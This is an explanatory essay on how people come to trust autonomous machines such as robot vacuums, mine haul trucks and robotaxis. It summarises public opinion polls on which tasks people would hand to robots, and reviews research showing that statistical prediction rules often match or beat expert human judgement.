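# Public trust in autonomous machines at home, in mines and on the road, and whether statistical decisions beat human judgement

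## What does it mean to trust a machine?

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions within a task, without a person directing each one. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a flat, an autonomous haul truck that carries ore or waste rock inside a mine with no driver, and a robotaxi, which is a taxi with no human driver on board. People hand some tasks to such machines without much thought and refuse to hand over others. Psychologists and engineers have studied that choice for about half a century, mostly under the name "trust in automation". They first studied mainly operators of industrial systems, and later the general public.

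### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for discussing trust in machines comes from research on people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as people's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which distinguishes trust from mere predictability. The paper gives the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what the boss will do, but they will still keep bad news to themselves. A robot vacuum that failed in the same way every week would likewise be predictable without being trusted.

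Their definition assumes that the other party acts with a will of its own, which a vacuum cleaner does not have. In 2004 Lee and See, two industrial engineers at the University of Iowa, adapted the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person is vulnerable if the machine's failure could harm them, even slightly. Someone who leaves for work with the robot vacuum running, for example, risks a damaged phone cable or rug fringe.

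Reliance is letting the machine do the task. Lee and See distinguished it from trust using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so one can occur without the other. One owner might trust a robot vacuum completely but never run it, because picking the toys off the floor takes longer than sweeping. Another might think little of the machine but run it daily because of a bad back. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who take advice from AI systems, also noted that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

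*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) pooled the published correlations between people's trust ratings and their actual use of automation, and found that the average correlation across people was low. In experiments where researchers made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use did. Lee and See had written that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. That may still be right as a tendency, but the later figures suggest it is a weak one, and trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

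Pollsters usually ask about a kind of machine, and many respondents have never used one. Those people's answers are close to what Mayer and colleagues called propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust before knowing anything about the particular party. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, measured this readiness directly. Their participants watched a video of two to four minutes about face recognition, either for policing or for paying in shops, and then rated nine statements about the technology on a five-point scale, without having to use it. Beltrão and colleagues treated the score as a baseline and wrote that it remains uncertain how far such a disposition carries over into behaviour. Lee and See reported that, between people, there is no reliable relationship between a person's trust in general and their trust in a specific partner.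 So somebody who tells a pollster that household robots are not to be trusted may be quite content with the one they own.

### What trust can rest on

Lee and See sorted the grounds for trusting a machine into three: performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the machine has done so far and how well. If a robot vacuum has stopped short of the stairs on fifty runs, its owner has grounds to expect it to stop on the next. This is the easiest kind of evidence to collect, but it covers only the conditions in which the owner collected it.

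Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. Many robot vacuums detect stairs with a light sensor that points at the floor and registers a drop when too little light bounces back. An owner who knows this can work out that a very dark rug might also register as a drop, and can expect the vacuum to stop there. The owner couldn't have predicted this from the vacuum's past runs on pale carpet.

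Purpose covers what the designers built the machine to do and whether the owner is using it for that. An owner has no reason to trust a vacuum made for dry floors on a wet bathroom floor, however well it has cleaned the hall. Purpose also includes whose interests the machine serves. A vacuum that maps the home with a camera may clean well, but its owner may still wonder who else sees the pictures.

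These grounds roughly correspond to the three that Mayer and colleagues identified for trust between people: ability, integrity and benevolence. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) observed that ability carries over to machines fairly well, while integrity and benevolence are awkward to apply to software that has no motives. Lee and See's answer was that automation embodies the intentions of its designers, though it has none of its own. That seems right, and it means one can sensibly ask whether the company that runs a robotaxi would ground the fleet after a bad week, even though it makes little sense to ask whether the robotaxi itself is benevolent.

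Lee and See concluded from studies of trust between people that trust based on several of these grounds tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly. An owner who knows only that the robot vacuum has a clean record has no other reason to trust it the first time it drags a cable off the desk. One who also understands the sensors can attribute the accident to thin black cables and go on trusting the vacuum elsewhere. People also acquire these grounds in different orders. Trust between people often starts from observed reliability and only later becomes faith in the other's motives. With machines, faith in the purpose can come first, since a buyer reads the box before the first run. Lee and See cited an experiment in which operators who received a written description of an automatic controller's purpose started out with a high level of faith in it.

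### Too much trust and too little

Trust in a machine should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the conditions at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Both terms compare a person's trust with the machine's trustworthiness, so nobody can diagnose either from the person's answers alone. Beltrão and colleagues proposed reading "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust, and a moderate-to-high score as healthy. This is sensible as a prompt to look closer, but complete trust in a pocket calculator is well calibrated, and moderate trust in a robot vacuum with a broken stair sensor is far too much.

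Lee and See added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An owner with poor resolution trusts a robot that misses a third of the crumbs about as much as one that misses one in a hundred. Specificity is how well trust reflects what each part of the machine can do at a given time. A robot vacuum may be good at finding its dock but bad at corners, and its stair sensors may work in January but be thick with dust by June. An owner who trusts every part equally and never revises that trust after purchase will be wrong about some of this, even if the overall level of trust is about right.

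In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation misuse, and its neglect or underuse disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but neither always does, because reliance depends on more than trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the other influences. For example, a tired owner who has doubts about a robot may still leave it running next to a full water bowl to avoid getting up.

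Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the problem is. Suppose a robot vacuum gets stuck in one run out of a hundred. Its alarm goes off every time this happens, but also in 5% of the runs when it doesn't. In a hundred runs, the owner can expect one true alarm and about five false ones. After checking on the vacuum needlessly about five times out of six, the owner will probably soon mute the alarm.

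Parasuraman and Riley had a further category, abuse, which is the fault of designers and managers rather than users. It occurs when they automate a function with little regard for the people still working around it, whose jobs become whatever the machine cannot do. For example, an office manager might replace the cleaners with robots and leave one caretaker to spend the night freeing the robots from chair legs.

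A good record of relying on a machine does not prove that trust in it is calibrated. Raees and Papangelis pointed out that someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will do well without telling its good advice from its bad. Appropriate reliance, in the sense they favour, requires people to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A household that runs its robot vacuum every day without mishap may have judged the machine well, or may not yet have had a mess the vacuum can't handle, such as dog vomit on the rug.

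### Bounded settings

The dog is one example of a more general problem, which is how well people can foresee what a machine will encounter. A bounded setting is a place or task whose conditions are limited and known in advance. A living room comes close. It has walls, furniture, a few cables and perhaps a staircase, and everyone agrees on what a clean floor is.

Decision theorists make a related distinction between small worlds and large ones. In a small world, one can list the possible situations and their consequences, and can in principle find any missing probabilities. In a large world, the list is incomplete and the goals may be unclear as well. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argued that calibrating trust is useful for small-world problems and that researchers have applied it well beyond them. Judging whether trust matches reliability requires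 a settled standard for when the machine is right, which large-world decisions often lack. Their argument concerns AI systems that give advice, so it applies only partly to vehicles. A driverless car on a public street has a fairly clear goal, to arrive without hitting anything, but nobody can list everything that might appear in front of it.

Two questions help to place a machine. How varied are the conditions, and who can be hurt?

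| Setting | How varied are the conditions? | Who can be hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Living-room floor | Not very: one home, the same furniture most days | Mostly belongings, sometimes a pet, seldom a person |
| Closed mine road | Not very: set routes, and the mine decides who enters | Workers, whom the mine can train and keep at a distance |
| Public street | Very: weather, roadworks, children, other drivers | Passengers, and strangers who never agreed to take part |

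The answers need not go together. A mine road is about as bounded as a workplace gets, yet a loaded haul truck can kill. People also partly create the bounds, as when a mine closes its roads to outsiders or the owner of a robot vacuum picks the cables up off the floor. Lee and See noted that trust tends to matter less in stable, well-structured environments, because little uncertainty remains.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

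On public roads, "self-driving" can refer to two different arrangements. With driver assistance, the system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and stay ready to take over. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sums this up as "You Drive, You Monitor". In driverless operation, the system does all the driving and the people on board are passengers. A robotaxi is driverless, but only within a limited service area, so its setting is again restricted.

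Engineers classify driving automation using SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the vehicle engineers' society that runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Assistance that both steers and brakes is Level 2. At Level 3, the system drives but a human must be available to take over on request. A robotaxi confined to its service area is Level 4. SAE assigns roles by the system's design rather than the human's actual behaviour, so a person who negligently stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between what this standard offers and what its audience, including car buyers, understands and needs. The confusion can be dangerous, because a person who treats driver assistance as driverless operation is misusing it. It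 also muddles the evidence, since crash records for driver assistance reflect a human and a machine together and cannot be used to judge driverless operation.

### Two claims

People who favour handing tasks to machines often rely on two factual claims. One is that autonomous machines deserve trust in bounded tasks. The other is that statistical decisions, made by a fixed rule or fitted model that always gives the same answer to the same inputs, are better than those of a person weighing each case mentally.

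The claim that a machine deserves trust and the claim that statistical rules beat human judgement are easily confused, but neither implies the other. A robot vacuum can deserve trust on a living-room floor even though almost anyone with an ordinary vacuum cleaner would clean the corners better. A formula might forecast which borrowers will default more accurately than any bank manager, but that doesn't tell us whether a car will brake for a child who runs out between parked vans. The record of machines at work is evidence for whether they deserve trust, while testing the claim about statistics requires studies in which rules and people judge the same cases. Laboratory experiments can show how trust and reliance shift when a machine's reliability changes. Opinion polls cannot settle either claim, though they are the best guide to what people expect of machines they have mostly never used.

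## Which tasks would people hand to a machine, and what reasons do they give?

Polls in which the same people rate several tasks are more useful here than polls about one machine. Someone who dislikes robots in general will rate every task low, but their ranking still shows which tasks they mind least. Several pollsters have done this since 2012. The order of the tasks is fairly similar across these polls, but the level of enthusiasm varies widely.

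### How people rank the tasks

The longest series comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's public opinion survey. In 2012 it surveyed about 26,750 people aged 15 and over in 27 countries for the European Commission. According to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012), a summary on a robotics news site, support was highest for robots in space exploration and manufacturing, and people opposed outright using robots to care for people. Respondents disliked even the idea of a robot walking their dog. In Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots*, 57% of British respondents named manufacturing as a priority for robots, while 61% wanted to ban them from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled. Only 11% wanted to ban them from domestic use.

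Eurobarometer interviewers also asked how comfortable people would feel with particular uses. Gnambs and Appel analysed 80,396 of these interviews from 2012, 2014 and 2017 in *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019). People were more comfortable with a robot that helps at work than with a robot surgeon in all three years, and more comfortable with it than with robot elder care or driverless cars in the two rounds that covered them. On a scale from 0 to 9, average comfort with robot help at work fell from 5.1 in 2012 to 4.2 in 2017, below the midpoint, and nearly all of the fall came after 2014. Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly over the same five years, from 2.9 to 3.2.

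In March 2016 the British Science Association released a poll covering a wider range of tasks, from watching crops to flying airliners. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) listed the results and noted that the association had not linked to the full survey, so the sample and exact questions are hard to check. In June 2018 Brookings, a US think tank, asked 2,021 adult internet users how interested they were in having each of three household robots. Google donated the use of its survey platform.

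The largest recent survey was commissioned by Hexagon, a company that sells measurement, positioning and autonomous systems to industries including manufacturing and mining. The firm Vitreous World surveyed 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports whether they would prefer a human or a robot for particular workplace tasks.

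| Survey | What the figures count | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer 2017, from Gnambs and Appel | Average comfort, 0 to 9 | Help at work 4.2 | Elder care 3.3, surgery 3.2, driverless car 2.9 |
| British Science Association 2016, from Robohub | "Want" robots to do it (higher) or "would not trust" them to (lower) | Monitoring crops 70%, search and rescue flights 48% | Flying airliners 62%, surgery 53%, driving buses 49% |
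| Brookings 2018 | Interested in having the robot | House cleaning 20%, home security 17% | Care of a child or ageing relative 9% |
| Hexagon 2025, adults | Prefer a robot to a human | Heavy lifting 68%, carrying and delivering 54%, monitoring hazards 52%, cleaning shared spaces 50% | Caregiving 12% |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. "Want" and "would not trust" are not opposites, so we cannot infer from the British poll that the other 51% would happily board a robot bus. Results also differ between polls about the same task. Brookings found that 20% of Americans were interested in a cleaning robot, whereas YouGov's *71% of citizens believe that robots will take away jobs*, another US poll, found that 59% wanted robots for house cleaning.

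The order of the tasks is more consistent than the percentages. TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot* gives Hexagon's figures for British adults alone: 56% for heavy lifting, 31% for cleaning shared spaces and 5% for caregiving. Each is well below the nine-country figure, but the order is the same. Hexagon has an obvious interest in finding that robots belong in industry, and its chief technology officer drew that conclusion from the results. But the European Commission and Brookings don't sell robots, and their respondents also put care near the bottom.

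At the bottom of the list, Eurobarometer respondents were slightly more comfortable with a robot looking after the elderly than with having surgery performed by one, and less comfortable still with riding in a driverless car.

Surveys within a single field, healthcare, suggest that people object to machines having power over them, as well as to physical danger. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center. Of the tasks listed, the most people were open to AI translating for patients and the fewest to AI deciding on insurance claims. Software that decides claims poses no direct physical danger, but it can deny someone payment for treatment. In *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* (2024), a survey of 1,092 Europeans, respondents found robots most threatening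 when the robots ranked patients by urgency or barred people from a building, according to the European Commission.

### Dirty, dangerous and dull

Roboticists have a slogan that robots suit work that is dirty, dangerous and dull. In *Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull* (2008), Takayama, Ju and Nass tested whether the public agrees. They recruited 250 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each person 28 occupations drawn at random from the 812 in a US Department of Labor database. Respondents marked, on a seven-point scale from robots to people, which would be more capable of each job and which they would be more comfortable with if both were equally capable. The researchers looked for job traits in the database that predicted the answers.

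Respondents tended to prefer robots for jobs that require memory, sharp perception or practical, hands-on work and, more surprisingly, for jobs built around service to others. They tended to prefer humans for jobs that require artistry, previous experience, evaluating information or a lot of dealing with other people. Job hazards, environmental conditions and routine, which are about the closest measures of the three Ds in the database, did not significantly predict these preferences. In a separate analysis, however, respondents preferred humans for jobs with good working conditions and security, such as chief executive, so the slogan may be partly true.

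However, these results come from a very weak model, which explained 6% of the variation in the ratings. More than half of that seems to come from a change in wording. The middle of the scale read "both robots and people" for half of the respondents and "either robots or people" for the other half. This difference had a standardised coefficient of 0.19. If a predictor is unrelated to the others, the square of its coefficient is the share of the variation it explains, here about 3.6%. Nine job traits together explain the remaining 2% or so. The low figure is partly due to noise, because only about nine people rated each occupation.

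Ju and Takayama, in *Should Robots or People Do These Jobs?* (2011), compared 134 robotics experts with 258 non-experts. The experts were a little more in favour of robots, averaging 4.09 on a seven-point scale against 3.84. Both groups thought robots should do jobs that demand dependability. Memory had counted in favour of robots in 2008 but now counted in favour of people among the non-experts, so it would be unwise to rely much on any single trait. The jobs with the widest gap between what non-experts thought robots should do and what they thought robots could do were earth driller, motorboat mechanic, and setter of crushing and grinding machines. Non-experts wanted robots in these jobs but doubted that they could do them. The three jobs seem to fit the description "dirty, dangerous and dull", but each job received so few ratings that chance must have helped decide which of the 812 ranked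 highest.

In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard separated doubts about AI's performance from moral objections to using it, which earlier studies had not done. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an imagined AI that does the job better than a human and more cheaply. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, so much of the resistance was about performance. The promise of a better and cheaper AI made no difference for clergy, childcare workers and therapists, which Friis and Riley attribute to a feeling that using AI in such jobs is wrong in itself.

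If they are right, tasks can rank near the bottom of a poll for different reasons. Many people who refuse a robot pilot might accept one that clearly flew better than humans, while those who refuse a robot nanny might not care how good it was. The institute's account doesn't cover pilots or surgeons, so this is a guess about them. Takayama and colleagues' results also don't fit it well. Their respondents gave similar ratings whether they were asked who was more capable or told to assume that robots and people were equally capable. Perhaps people prefer a machine only if it is better than a person, or perhaps respondents didn't follow the instruction.

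### Reasons for handing a task over

BEHAVIOR-1K, a research benchmark, includes a ranked list of the household activities people want robots to do. *Why Automate This?* (2025) points out that the list shows which tasks people want to hand over, but not whether those tasks are slow or merely unpleasant. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, who surveyed 197 people about ten jobs that AI might take over, also described the reasons behind such judgements as under-explored.

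When pollsters do ask about reasons in favour, people mention speed and safety most. In Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026), the first release from its survey, 51% of adults named productivity as a main benefit of robots at work and 50% named safety. Compare the Cloud's *UK leads world in robot anxiety* words the two answers more fully, as "productivity and speed" and keeping people safer by doing risky jobs. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that over 70% of Europeans believe robots and AI improve productivity.

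Removing people from danger is the reason with the broadest support, though people can agree with it without committing to much. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) reports that 85% of Europeans in late 2014 agreed that robots are necessary for dangerous or difficult jobs. Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* found that in May 2017 the same share of 4,135 US adults favoured limiting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for humans. The Europeans were supporting the use of robots while the Americans were supporting a limit on it, and someone could easily hold both views.

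The evidence that people value machines for their capacity to process information is less direct. Half of the adults in Hexagon's survey preferred a robot to a human for looking things up, and 53% wanted a robot assistant that could take measurements or do simple research. YouGov found support for a more modest reason, with about three in four Americans agreeing that robots can do things humans do not want to do.

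Advocates of automation also point out that machines do not get tired and have no emotions. Neither Hexagon's releases nor Pew's summary includes a figure for how many people give these reasons. Ju and Takayama found that experts and non-experts alike preferred robots for jobs that demand dependability, which is probably the closest people come to citing tirelessness as a reason. People seem, if anything, to count the lack of emotion against machines, since few would choose one to look after the sick.

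Another reason one has to infer from the answers is that failure would do little harm. This fits the enthusiasm for crop monitoring, where a mistake means losing some crops. It also fits a 2014 finding that 42% of Europeans were comfortable with an autonomous vehicle carrying goods, but only 35% with travelling in one themselves. It doesn't fit search and rescue or hazard monitoring, where someone may die if the machine fails. For those tasks, people may want to keep human rescuers out of danger.

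### Reasons for refusing

Researchers have learned more about refusals from open-ended questions, which let people answer in their own words. In 2017, Pew asked Americans whether they would use several kinds of automation, and asked the reluctant ones why. Nearly six in ten would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and about as many would not ride in a driverless vehicle. Roughly three-quarters would not apply for a job if a computer program chose among the applicants.

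Their reasons varied with the task. About seven in ten of those who refused the driverless ride mentioned a lack of trust, a fear of losing control or general worries about safety. "I don't trust it" nearly restates the refusal, so the fear of losing control explains more. On caregivers and hiring programs, people wrote more about human contact and human decision-making, and doubted that even the most advanced machine could replicate them. About 70% of all respondents expected robot caregivers to ease the burden on families, while 64% expected them to leave old people feeling more isolated.

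Human involvement reassured some people, but far from all. Pew found that 48% would feel better about a robot caregiver if a human operator could watch it remotely at all times, and 57% would feel better about a hiring program if it only did the initial screening before an in-person interview. Nine years later, Yam and colleagues found that Americans still wanted a human to review what AI does in healthcare. About half also thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors.

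Worries about data are prominent in the more recent surveys. When Hexagon asked what troubled people most about robots at work, 51% of adults chose hacking or misuse, while 41% chose malfunction or physical harm and 41% chose job losses. About half of Yam and colleagues' respondents expected AI to make health information less secure. In September 2026 the science news site Live Science asked its readers about having a humanoid housekeeper, and *Maybe robots can maintain houseplants* reported over 600 votes. The most popular answer, at 42%, was to let the robot take the chores, while 36% refused to trust it with their "dishes (or data)". The voters were volunteers picking from jokey options, so the percentages mean little, but the comments are more realistic than polls often are. One reader who was willing to use the robot wrote, "I doubt my wife would approve of the job the robot did."

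### Imagined robots and loaded wording

In 2012, 87% of Europeans had never used a robot, and by late 2014 only one in seven had. YouGov found that 78% of Americans had never seen one in person. People with so little experience have to imagine the robot, partly from the pollster's description. Eurobarometer interviewers began with a definition that gave three examples: a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner, and search and rescue in disasters. Respondents favoured these same kinds of task, so the definition may have affected some of the ranking. Hexagon told its respondents that a robot may work "completely on its own or with human guidance", so some of them may have been judging a machine with a person at the controls. In the same survey, 56% of British adults said they consider AI chatbots to be robots.

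In 2014, 82% of Europeans who had used a robot were positive about robots, compared with 60% of those who had not. Experience may have made them more positive, or people who already like robots may be more likely to buy them. In Hexagon's table, Chinese adults were the most likely to have seen or used a robot, at 75%, yet 44% of them worried that something might go wrong, the same share as in Germany. That does not fit neatly with Hexagon's claim that anxiety is closely correlated with how rarely people meet robots.

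People can give completely different answers about automation depending on whether a machine would assist workers or replace them. The Poznań University of Economics and Business paper *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94–96% of Friis and Riley's respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, but support for full automation covered only 30% of occupations. The first figure is a share of respondents and the second a share of occupations, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain it away.

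Takayama and colleagues found in 2008 that respondents favoured robots more when the rating scale suggested that robots would work alongside people rather than replace them. Ju and Takayama later found the reverse, with average support for robots of 4.14 when the scale suggested replacement and 3.79 when it suggested working together. They wondered whether the changed economic climate had shifted attitudes. However, they describe their non-expert answers as previous data, so some may come from the 2008 study. If so, the reversal would be due more to the analysis, which averaged each person's ratings, whereas the earlier one used the median rating for each job.

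Support for handing care to a machine may depend more on the question's wording than support for any other task. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist whom Hexagon quoted alongside its results, said that most people say no to being looked after by a robot but yes to technology that helps them stay independent at home for longer, though the two may be the same technology. Whitby gave no figures, but two British polls partly support him. In 2012, 61% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled, while in 2016, 49% wanted robots to perform domestic tasks for the elderly or the disabled. British opinion may have softened in those four years, but the change in wording from "care" to "domestic tasks" seems the more likely explanation.

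## Do statistical decisions beat human judgement?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, on whether professionals or formulas make better predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will do well at law school or a prisoner will reoffend if released. Meehl called the professional's method clinical and the formula's method statistical, or actuarial. The two methods differ only in how they combine the facts. If a psychiatrist rates a patient's mood by eye and a fixed rule turns that rating into a prediction, the prediction is still statistical.

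*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the terms of Meehl's contest between statistical rules and clinicians. Both sides use the same recorded information to predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur, and the winner is whichever is more accurate on average over many cases. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

### What the comparisons found

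Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the finding that the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one study.

In the oldest of these studies, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 1,000 parole cases from Illinois using 21 facts about each man, such as his offence, his age and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess gave each man one point for every fact in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

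Accounts differ on how well this score did against two prison psychiatrists. In Meehl's version, the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the score when predicting success (85% and 80%, against 76%) and much less accurate when predicting failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). Recht reports 86% for the score on successes and 51% on failures, using a cut-off of ten points. The two versions may use different cut-offs. In both, the score classified every man, while the psychiatrists could set doubtful cases aside.

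Another of Meehl's studies followed 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus an interview, an eight-page form and several more tests. The clerk's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, while the counsellors' predictions correlated .35 and .69. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 no better than chance.) The differences were not statistically significant, so the two methods tied, even though the counsellors had more information.

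Meehl generalised cautiously, because nearly all of the studies dealt with one of three outcomes: success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. The evidence is now much broader. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported in *Science* that the statistical method had equalled or beaten the clinical one in virtually all of nearly 100 comparisons. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6–16%. In Recht's version of the tally, formulas did better in 46% of the studies and clinicians in just under 6%, and the remaining 48% were close to ties. In a second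 meta-analysis, from 2006, the statistical method did better on 52% of 48 predictions and clinicians on 10%, and the two were about equal on 38%.

Formulas seldom predicted worse than people, and they cost much less to use than psychiatrists. But in about half of the comparisons the two did about equally well, so "statistics beats judgement" is a little too strong.

### Why a simple rule wins

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that adding up points can match years of training because experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded various features of each, and then rated the disease's overall severity. These ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors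 had coded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them.

Combining several measures into one judgement is hard because it requires deciding how much each should count. Suppose one applicant to graduate school has an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a better test score can make up for worse grades, but few know how many points make up for a given difference in grades. Someone reading a hundred files may weigh the two differently from one day to the next, whereas a formula applies the same weights to every applicant.

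Vivid details also distract people. Dawes mentions people who object to a formula because they once knew somebody who did well despite a poor score. Psychologists have found that a single memorable case often sways people more than statistics about many cases. A formula ignores the memorable case because it is not among its inputs. This is a drawback when the detail matters, but usually it doesn't.

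The remaining advantage is that a formula has no noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Statisticians measure overall error by squaring each miss and taking the average, which gives the mean squared error. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the average judgement is from the truth. Noise is how widely the judgements scatter around their average, measured as a standard deviation.

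Suppose five doctors forecast that a patient will stay in hospital for 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 days, and the patient stays for 10. The doctors missed by 2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 days, so their mean squared error is 12. Bias contributes 4 of this, because the average forecast is 12 days, which is 2 too many, and 2 squared is 4. Noise, the spread of the forecasts around their average, contributes the other 8. The forecasts lie 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 days from that average, and the squares of these distances average 8. A rule that always forecasts 12 days for such a patient has the same bias but no noise, so its squared error is 4, a third of the doctors'.

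The doctor who predicted 10 days was exactly right and beat the rule, but nobody could have identified that doctor beforehand. A rule can also do worse than the doctors through bias alone. If the rule had predicted 14 days, its squared error would have been 16, worse than the doctors' 12. If the five doctors had averaged their forecasts, they would have predicted 12 days and done as well as the rule, but that would have required employing five doctors.

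Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition when predictions are scored by averages. If a forecaster has only the recorded facts about people, and those facts are identical for everyone in a group, the best forecast is the same for all of them and depends only on how often the outcome occurs in the group. One such score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If 70% of parolees with a certain record stay out of trouble, forecasting 70% for everyone scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. A parole officer who follows a worthless hunch, and forecasts 90% for half of the group and 50% for the other half, averages 0.25. The extra 0.04 is again noise, equal to the square of the 0.2 by which the officer's forecasts differ from 70%.

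This argument proves that the ideal forecaster would behave like a statistical rule. We still need the comparisons to learn whether a particular formula, fitted to old records, comes anywhere near that ideal, and how noisy real parole officers are.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

If noise causes much of the error in people's judgements, removing it should improve those judgements without any training. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on a task that psychologists believed needed an expert eye for patterns. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

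For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the true diagnoses in the fitting, so the formulas could reflect only the psychologists' habits. Yet 86% of the formulas predicted the true diagnoses better than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still outperformed the psychologists.

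An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work accounts for the result:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best linear formula can predict the diagnoses. G is how closely the judge's formula resembles the best formula, and Rs is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula. C is the judge's skill at predicting what a linear formula misses. The model's accuracy is G × Re, because its ratings match the judge's formula exactly and add nothing beyond it.

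For the typical psychologist, G was .68 and Re was .46, so the model's accuracy, which is their product, was .31. Multiplying that by Rs, which was only .77, lowers it to .24. C was .08, so the skill left out of the formula adds back about .05. The total is .29, close to the psychologists' average accuracy of .28. They did know something that their formulas left out, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

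The gain from .28 to .31 is small. Goldberg got a larger gain by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which reached .35. Modeling this average didn't improve on it, presumably because the averaging had already removed most of the noise. A formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others reached .44, compared with .39 for the best individual psychologist.

Dawes then asked how much of such models' success came from the judges' weights. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, built 10,000 models for each prediction task, using random weights with the correct signs, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. They also tried putting all the variables on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

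| What they predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judges at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

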